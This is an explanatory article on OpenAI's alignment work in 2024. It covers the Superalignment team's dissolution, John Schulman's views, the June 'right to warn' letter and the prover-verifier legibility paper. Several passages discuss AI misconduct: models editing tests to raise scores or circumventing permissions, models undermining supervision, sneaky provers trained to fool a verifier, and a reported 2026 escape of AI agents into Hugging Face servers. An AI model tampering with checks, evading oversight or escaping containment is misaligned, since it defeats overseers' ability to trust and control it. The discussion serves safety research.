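# OpenAI's alignment work under John Schulman, May to August 2024

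## How John Schulman came to lead OpenAI's alignment work

John Schulman is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI. From mid-May to 5 August 2024, he led its research on AI alignment, which is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. He took over after the previous heads of that research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within hours of each other. Leike publicly complained that OpenAI was neglecting safety, and the company broke up their team the same week.

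Developers train systems such as ChatGPT in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of web pages and code. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of document, but it makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions. The second stage, post-training, turns it into a useful assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or grade the model's answers, a second model learns from those judgments to estimate how much a person would approve of any answer, and the developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

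### The Superalignment team

In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Leike, its head of alignment, argued that people would not be able to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. They concluded that RLHF and the company's other alignment techniques would "not scale to superintelligence". They announced a new group, the Superalignment team, and gave it four years to find methods that would.

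Their plan was to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. They needed scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people, often helped by AI, judge work they could not reliably check unaided. They also wanted to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. As a final test, they would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their checks caught them.

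OpenAI backed the project with a pledge of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, in practice time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The pledge was less exact than it sounds. "To date" fixed the base at what the company had secured by July 2023, so the pledge would be a shrinking share of the total as the company grew. OpenAI gave no yearly schedule. It was also a little vague about who would receive the compute, which it promised to "the problem of superintelligence alignment", with the new team as its chief research bet and other teams expected to contribute.

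### The resignations of May 2024

By the spring of 2024, Sutskever had been absent from the work for months. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he had voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. Some reports said he still co-led the team remotely, but people familiar with the team told Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, that he had no access to its work after Thanksgiving 2023 and no part in directing it (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

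On Tuesday 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. He said he was confident that the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI about as capable as a person in all areas. Almost immediately afterwards, Leike posted "I resigned" without giving a reason.

Leike resigned on Tuesday 14 May and worked until Thursday. Kahn dated the resignation to Friday, but Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, had already quoted the two-word post on Wednesday morning. On Friday, Leike published a thread explaining his reasons, which opened with the words "Yesterday was my last day", as quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. The later accounts conflated his resignation with this thread.

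In his Friday thread, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects of AI on society. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Most papers quoted his line that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the same day, in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, that he ended by telling OpenAI's staff he was counting on them to change the culture from inside.

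News of the team's end also came that Friday. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it would integrate the group more deeply across its research efforts instead of keeping it as a separate unit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024). The company reassigned the team's remaining members, about 25 people by Kahn's count, to other groups.

There is a respectable case for dispersing the safety researchers. Those who sit beside the people building the models can influence those models, and a separate safety group is easy to ignore. Holmes took this case seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety high enough priority. The obvious drawback is that a dispersed group has no leader of its own to ask for chips, and Leike had just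 complained about access to them.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on Saturday 18 May. They thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model, but they emphasised "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and the "empirical understanding" that comes from it. The running chronology *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* concluded that this polite, impersonal reply didn't really say anything, which seems too harsh. Kahn read it as a turn towards testing models then in development and away from theory about how to make later ones safe. The difference in outlook is real, though "theory" is unfair to a team that had planned from the start to run experiments on existing models, and whose best-known paper, from December 2023, had a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Sutskever and Leike had started from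 the premise that methods which work on today's models will fail on much smarter ones, and tests of today's models are weak evidence about whether they will.

### What happened to the 20%

Kahn's article, published on 21 May, supported Leike's remark about compute. Half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team told him that OpenAI never gave the team close to a fifth of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. They said OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below the promised level. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, known inside the company as "flex" compute, but leaders routinely turned the team down. According to these people, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati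 and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

One of the six added that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into the four years. By then it was well behind on either of the first two readings, but on the third it could have been giving the team far too little compute without technically breaking its promise.

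The sources also disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five of them said that access to compute got worse after the November fight over Altman. That would fit their claim that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win an argument about chips. Another source said the group had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts may be right, since an existing shortage could have worsened after November. But if the lone source is right, the loss of Sutskever's influence cannot fully explain the shortage, and the pledge looks doubtful from the day OpenAI made it.

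Kahn's sources had reason to be anonymous, because they feared for their jobs or for equity that OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk. They may also have shared a grievance. But Leike had made the core complaint under his own name, and TechCrunch had separately reported, citing someone on the team, that requests for compute were often denied. The claim that the team received much less compute than it had been led to expect is about as well established as anonymous reporting allows, though Kahn had no figure for the shortfall.

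Two years later, in April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker investigation that put the team's actual share of compute at around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that figure uses the same base as the pledge, it is less than half of even the 5%-a-year reading. It is consistent with the early years of the most forgiving reading, in which most of the compute would have come at the end, but the team did not last long enough to show whether its share would have risen.

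The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that spring added little to the New Yorker's account of the Superalignment team's budget. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its non-profit mission, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman all testified, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The judge had told the lawyers in advance that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". That testimony concerned how much the work mattered to him, not the size of the team's budget. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).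 The claims it decided did not depend on the compute pledge.

### Schulman's earlier work and his new post

Schulman had led the creation of ChatGPT and co-led the post-training team. He was an author of some of the most cited papers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward. He specialised in RLHF, the technique Sutskever and Leike expected to fail.

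He described that work at length in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Before ChatGPT, he had worked on WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser, and had noticed that people always want to ask a follow-up. The next version therefore had to hold a conversation. Chat also turned out to be easier to train, because the people grading answers found the instruction "complete this text helpfully" confusing, but everyone had some idea of how a helpful robot should behave.

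In that period, early versions of the model would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi when they could do neither. Schulman's team wrote around 30 examples, as he remembered it, in which the assistant explained that it lacked such an ability. The correction carried over to many kinds of abilities that the examples didn't mention. The episode bears on his later optimism, because he concluded that fairly simple methods could make good progress on problems that outsiders took for deep flaws in language models.

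On 14 May it seemed that Schulman would take over the Superalignment team, but three days later the team no longer existed. According to Bloomberg, as summarized in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves 'Superalignment Team,' Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*, OpenAI had named him "scientific lead" for its alignment work. When the company set up a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May, it listed him as "head of alignment science". Both titles suggest that he set the direction of research, while the researchers now worked in several parts of the company.

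### His views on alignment

Metacast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024) dates the release of Patel's interview to 15 May, the day after the resignations. The interview was recorded before 8 May, when OpenAI released the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, because Schulman says the company is about to release it. Patel introduces him as the leader of post-training. Schulman was not yet responsible for alignment, so his opinions in the interview are more candid than a statement on taking office would be, and probably less considered.

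Patel asked what OpenAI would do if AGI arrived within a year. Schulman thought that was unlikely, though he said it might take only two or three. If AGI came much sooner than expected, he said, the company might want to slow training and deployment until it was fairly sure it could handle the system safely. That could mean not training an even smarter version, isolating the system from the outside world while training it, or limiting the scale of its release. "Our understanding is still rudimentary in a lot of ways," he added.

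Patel pointed out that rivals would reach the same level while OpenAI waited. Schulman agreed that developers would need to coordinate. Without agreed limits, he said, each would try to stay ahead and might compromise safety to do it. He thought an agreement was possible because so few organisations could afford to train the largest models, but he was not sure how long it could last. When Patel asked what everyone would be waiting for during a pause, Schulman said he had no good answer.

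He hoped that none of this would be necessary. A long pause followed by a sudden release would let what he called "potential energy" build up. He preferred a steady series of small releases, each a little better than the last, with safety and alignment improving in step with capability and the option of slowing down if things began to look frightening. If capability did jump suddenly, he thought developers should test the system in simulated deployments harsher than any real deployment they planned, and run evaluations throughout training for both misbehaviour and unexpected leaps in skill. They should also monitor the system after release, so that safety would not depend only on the model being well aligned.

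This is a sensible engineer's programme, close to what Altman and Brockman wrote a few days later. Its weakness is that it relies on gradual change. Developers can learn something about the next generation of models from tests and monitors designed around the current one only if the two generations are not too different.

Schulman said that OpenAI's way of training models with RLHF "does feel very safe", because the model is only trying to produce a message that pleases a person and isn't concerned with anything else in the world. But he said a model that takes a long series of actions with software tools might have reason to do "wacky things" along the way. He also said the current methods might not be enough for high-stakes uses, where the interests of users, developers and the public conflict.

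### Mowshowitz's objection

A week after the interview, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, went through it line by line in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman* (2024). He knew by then what job Schulman had taken, and his verdict was more favourable than one might expect from a harsh critic of OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought Schulman had no good plan for alignment but was far less confused about lacking one than most people in similar positions. He also thought that Schulman, as a founder who had shipped products, would have the standing to fight for resources. Given everything else that had happened at the company, Schulman seemed to him the best-case choice for the role.

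Mowshowitz worried that the alignment methods of 2024 would not scale to much more capable models. Schulman expected AI to be able to do his own job in about five years, yet talked as if those methods would keep working until then. Mowshowitz expected many of the assumptions behind the methods to fail together once a model was clever enough to get around them.

Mowshowitz's most specific complaint was about Schulman's comments on instrumental convergence. This is the argument that an AI with almost any goal will find the same intermediate steps useful, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off, and so might seek power without being asked to. Schulman found it hard to picture this happening with a well-specified task, such as writing a small web application, but conceded that an open-ended instruction such as "make money" was different. Mowshowitz thought he was dismissing a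 real danger, because a model with a bounded task can still act outside the limits that any person would take for granted.

Schulman has the stronger argument on whether a model would try to take over the world. A system whose goal is money can always use more of it, whereas an application can be finished, and seizing power would take far more effort than writing one. But even a bounded task can have a score with no upper limit. Schulman himself described the model's incentive as producing "a very high quality output", and a model can nearly always raise the quality, or its chance of success, a little. Some ways of doing so are easy but unwelcome. If automated tests grade the application, a model with access to the test files can improve its score by editing the tests. If it lacks a permission it needs, it may look for a way around the restriction. Mowshowitz's objection establishes this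 smaller kind of overreach, which requires no ambition beyond the task.

Training also does not show that the model cares only about approval. It rewards answers that score well, whatever the model's reason for producing them, so a model that had learned to behave well under supervision for some other reason would get the same scores. Sutskever and Leike had raised this problem in a footnote to their 2023 announcement, where they listed assumptions that might not last, including that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training.

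Schulman's confidence was reasonable for a chatbot that writes one message at a time and then stops, since such a model can do little on the way to its answer. But earlier in the same interview he had predicted that within a year or two models would carry out whole coding projects by themselves, writing files, running tests and correcting their mistakes, and that OpenAI would train them to do this.

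## The June 2024 "right to warn" letter

Leike's thread stood out because so few of the people leaving OpenAI explained themselves in public. On the day he posted it, Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, attributed the silence to contracts that made departing staff choose between their freedom to criticise the company and equity that was probably worth millions of dollars. The dispute over those contracts led directly to the open letter of 4 June.

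### The exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which they promised not to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. It went well beyond the usual duty to keep trade secrets, because it also barred criticism based only on public facts.

OpenAI's leverage over departing staff was their equity. Staff often received most of their expected pay as ownership stakes, called units, which vest over time. Employees generally assume that a vested stake is theirs for good, but under OpenAI's exit terms, someone who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised the company, could lose all of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign, expecting to lose his units. He later wrote that he and his wife had decided his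 freedom to speak mattered more than the units.

On 22 May Vox published some of the paperwork. The standard letter gave a departing employee 60 days to sign or forfeit vested units, but in two cases the documents expired after seven days. One person asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another hired a lawyer and still refused to sign. OpenAI then told him it would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which holders of private stock can cash out. This threat was nearly as strong as forfeiture, since units that nobody can sell are of little use, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

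On 18 May, Altman apologised for the clause and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day threat, according to Vox, and Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that holds OpenAI's equity. Those papers allowed OpenAI to cancel the vested units of anyone it dismissed and to decide who could sell their units.

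Altman's signature shows that he approved the papers, but not that he had read the clauses. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov by then worked for a rival, Anthropic, though he also had much of his savings in OpenAI equity and stood to lose money if Musk won. Goldman describes no new document behind the accusation. How much Altman knew remains unsettled, but he conceded from the start that he should have known.

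Staff questioned Altman and other executives about the contract at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted one exception, for "mutual" clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell on equal terms in tender offers and that it did not expect this to change.

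### The letter of 4 June

Less than two weeks later, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had worked there for three years. The other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI scientists, endorsed the letter.

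All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two who had left. None explained their own decision, but the group wrote that some of them feared retaliation. One recent case was that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team whom OpenAI had dismissed that April, officially for leaking. On the day of the letter he gave his own account on Patel's podcast, which Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that the company later told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. He said the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. This is only his side, though Mowshowitz had seen no denial from OpenAI more than a week later.

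Nanda, the only current employee of any company to sign by name, said he had nothing to report about his present or former employers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI should have to earn public trust, and because he did not want the letter to be only about OpenAI.

Schulman, who had led alignment for less than three weeks, is not among the named signatories. His absence doesn't show what he thought of the letter, since most of those who signed had already left the company, and a current manager might have many reasons to keep their name off it.

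The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are. In 2024 the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and no duty to share it with the public. Because the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, the signatories did not trust them to volunteer it. That left employees to disclose it, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the company.

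The signatories argued that whistleblower law was insufficient because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts. For example, if a company cut short its tests of a dangerous model to meet a launch date, and no law required those tests, an employee who revealed this could lose their job with little legal protection.

### The four commitments

The signatories asked every advanced AI company, not only OpenAI, to make four promises.

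- **No ban on criticism.** A company would neither make nor enforce agreements against criticising it over risk, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". OpenAI had already given up most of its non-disparagement clauses. The second half would have gone further, because shutting a critic out of a tender offer hinders a vested benefit without cancelling it.
- **An anonymous way to report.** Current and former staff would be able to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation, through a process whose anonymity they could verify. An ordinary company hotline falls short of this in two ways. The caller has to trust the company not to trace the call, and the company decides who hears about it.
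- **Open criticism.** Employees would be free to raise risks with the same bodies and also with the public, provided that they protected trade secrets. In practice, a researcher could say publicly that the company's safety work was inadequate, but not publish the technical details. A good deal would depend on how broadly the company defined a secret.
- **No retaliation for disclosing confidential information as a last resort.** If other processes had failed, an employee could make confidential information about risks public without being punished for it.

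### OpenAI's reply and the objections

OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the four promises. A spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). The company also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff.

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, gave a much fuller answer in a post that Mowshowitz quoted. He thought some protection for whistleblowers was sensible, but that leaking confidential information from a leading AI lab could itself be dangerous. He wrote that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He also feared it would undermine an informal bargain that had served the field well, in which AI companies let employees talk publicly about catastrophe as much as they liked, on the one condition that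 they kept secrets. If managers came to see safety researchers as likely leakers, they might stop sharing information with them.

The signatories had anticipated part of this. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first and go public only as a last resort. "Carte blanche" therefore overstates the arrangement they ultimately wanted. But they also wrote that employees should remain free to go to the public until such a process existed, and in June 2024 it did not. They did not name anyone to decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. Presumably the employee would decide, which is what worried Achiam.

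Mowshowitz thought the first three promises should be uncontroversial and that the last was "asking a lot". He suggested that some rules are worth keeping even though people should break them in an emergency and accept the consequences. That approach would protect secrets better, but it relies on employees being willing to ruin themselves. A confidential channel to a regulator seems a better answer to Achiam, because it gets the information to someone outside the company without publishing it. But the regulator would need the expertise to understand the report and the power to act on it.

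Mowshowitz also doubted that secrecy was the only condition of the bargain. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI had held it against him that he told a think tank and a friend that AGI would probably become a government project, even though this revealed no secrets.

Others complained that the letter lacked substance. Platformer noted that Kokotajlo had made just one specific allegation in the accompanying New York Times article, that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a centre for machine safety at Northwestern University, criticised the signatories for dwelling on legal protection when they could have spoken out about the dangers straight away. The signatories had a fair answer, since they were protesting about their own confidentiality agreements. The Bing allegation also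 gained support when Microsoft later reversed its denial that it had tested GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it.

### The complaint to the SEC and the letters from Congress

In June, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about the contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July, and the letter became public on 13 July. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explained. According to the whistleblowers, OpenAI's agreements made no exception for such reports, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made employees give up SEC whistleblower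 rewards.

The whistleblowers' case was narrower than the open letter's, because the SEC rule protects reports about breaches of securities law, not warnings about AI. But the rule let them allege a breach of an existing law, which the risks themselves did not. They argued that the SEC should act even though OpenAI was changing its contracts, and cited the engineering company KBR, which the SEC sanctioned in 2015 despite its agreement to correct its wording. Their lawyer told The Washington Post, for *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation.

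On 22 July five senators, led by Brian Schatz, sent Altman a letter with twelve questions. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and asked whether it would also stop punishing critics in other ways, such as excluding them from tender offers. Because OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers, the senators asked whether it did so too. They also asked whether independent experts could test its systems before release, and whether it would let the US government examine its next major model in advance.

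They first asked whether OpenAI still planned to give 20% of "its computing resources" to safety research. That would have been more than OpenAI pledged in 2023, because the pledge did not grow with the company's computing power.

Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI had set up its anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024, before the Vox reports and the open letter. He wrote that the company's employee handbook now prohibited retaliation and allowed staff to report to any government agency. He also said the company had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees. If that is accurate, OpenAI had by then dropped the exception it had made in May for mutual clauses.

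Other members of Congress were not satisfied. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for its revised contracts and for the number of times since 2023 that employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. The second question was clever because, if the contracts had required the company's consent, OpenAI should have had a record of the requests and its answers.

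Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan followed with a letter to Altman on 8 August, three days after Schulman announced that he was leaving. They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They also asked which document would prevail if the handbook allowed a disclosure and an employment contract forbade it. This mattered because a promise in the handbook would do little to protect an employee whose contract overrode it. Warren and Trahan misdescribed the June letter, writing that its signatories had "lost confidence" that OpenAI would behave responsibly. The June letter contains no such statement and does not single out OpenAI, though Kokotajlo had said something very similar about his own resignation.

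### Saunders's testimony

On 17 September 2024 Saunders appeared before a Senate judiciary subcommittee and attached the June letter to his evidence. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) gave some of the detail that critics had found missing from the letter. He said that for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that the Superalignment team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Leike had made the same complaint about resources in May, as had Kahn's anonymous sources.

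Saunders described the security holes without explaining how anyone could have used them, which shows that a warning can be specific without revealing much. This may be harder when the danger comes from a model's capabilities, since the evidence itself could be information the company has good reason to protect. Saunders asked Congress for legal protection for whistleblowers, a clear point of contact in government, and independent testing of models before and after release.

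### Whistleblower protection in 2026

California has since adopted part of what the signatories wanted in SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious AI incidents. Employers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to deal with it, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The law covers dangers that do not involve a crime, which the signatories had identified in 2024 as the main gap in existing protections. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

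SB 53 is still much narrower than the four promises. It doesn't cover most of a company's staff, and it doesn't protect anyone who takes a concern to the press or an independent research organisation. This meets Achiam's objection, because confidential information stays with the company and the authorities, but it leaves out the signatories' last resort of going to the public.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October 2026, reporting that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later the three published a letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, on which Schulman had sat in 2024. In it they denied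 mishandling sensitive information.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say what they had shared.

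Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also wrote that the company's statements about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

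Balesni's defence closely resembles Aschenbrenner's in 2024. If the three researchers are right, OpenAI punished the kind of contact with outside experts that the June signatories had asked companies to allow, and that OpenAI itself had arranged with METR. If OpenAI is right, the researchers broke the one condition of the bargain Achiam had described. The promise of open criticism in the signatories' letter would not have settled the dispute, because it made an exception for trade secrets and other intellectual property, and the two sides disagree about whether the researchers shared anything sensitive. An outsider cannot tell which account is correct without knowing what the researchers sent and to whom.

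## The July 2024 prover-verifier paper

On 17 July 2024, four days after the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC became public, OpenAI published *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024), a paper on scalable oversight. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied legibility, how easily a reader can check whether a model's written solution is correct. They found that a common training method can reduce legibility, and they tested a way to protect it.

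The researchers first took a model that solved primary-school maths problems step by step and trained it with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The model became far more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each question in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. According to OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from less heavily trained versions. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model could not reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

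### Completeness and soundness

The remedy adapts a game that Cem Anil and colleagues described in 2021. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy checker gets help from a powerful, untrusted partner.

Kirchner and colleagues wanted the two models to have two properties:

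- **Completeness.** The helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every one of those solutions.
- **Soundness.** The verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same model family that is trying to fool it.

A verifier can easily have one property without the other. It can accept every correct solution by accepting everything, or avoid accepting incorrect solutions by rejecting everything.

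Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right answer to problem x, and 0 otherwise. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solution h(x) satisfies c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every x. Soundness means that for every prover s in the family and every x, if c(x, s(x)) = 0 then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

They proved that, under ideal conditions, these properties hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first, the prover gives its best response, and neither can gain by changing. The proof assumes that a prover can represent any rule for turning problems into solutions, which real models cannot, and it does not guarantee that training will find the equilibrium. In the experiments, they settled for high rates of success and a verifier that could withstand a limited set of attacks.

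### A round of training

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the prover was pre-trained with roughly a thousand times as much compute as the verifier. The problems came from a standard set of primary-school maths questions, plus 100,000 generated by ChatGPT. The researchers split them in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same question.

In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the prover. They then trained the prover against that verifier in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. A single model played both roles, with instructions specifying which one. The instructions for the sneaky role were to include a subtle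 flaw, supposedly as a study aid.

The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round and restarted both models from their original state. The next verifier therefore trained on examples of the tricks that had fooled the previous one.

The reward that worked best was "signed relative convincingness". The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem, and the researchers subtract the batch's average verifier score from each score. If the resulting centred score V′ is above zero, the reward is a × b × V′, where a is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and b is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1. An invented batch of four solutions would earn the following:

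| Solution | Centred score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Incorrect | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The correct solution with a score of −1 gets no reward, even in the helpful role, because the verifier rated it less convincing than average. The reward therefore pushes the prover towards solutions that a weaker model can follow.

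It also breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, that any solution which fits its role earns more than any solution which doesn't. In the helpful role, a wrong answer with a centred score of 0.5 loses only 0.5, while a correct answer just below average loses 1. The researchers tried a reward that followed the assumption more closely, but it worked worse. They suspected that the helpful and sneaky solutions had quickly drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths. With the reward that worked better, a very small model could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round.

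### How the errors changed

In one test problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya. Aliya is 3, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9, then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. A reader can catch this error by checking the multiplication. In the third round, the prover multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

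Not every late error was this subtle. One third-round solution contained the claim that November has 11 days, yet the verifier scored it highly. In a broader and more reliable test, the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, so the flaws were becoming more localised, with sounder work around them.

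### Results

The helpful prover kept about half of the accuracy gain from training only for correctness. By the end of training, people could judge its solutions about as well as those of the original model. Kirchner and colleagues called the lost accuracy a "legibility tax", citing a 2022 post by Leike.

The main human study used 75 contractors, who made 15,983 judgements and each worked for no more than four hours. The researchers mixed solutions from different stages of training and did not tell the contractors whether they had judged correctly. They removed four people whose results were no better than chance.

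The verifier also became harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack it, and in later rounds these generally needed more training to find a weakness. Larger verifiers resisted the attacks better. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within the 8,000 training steps allowed.

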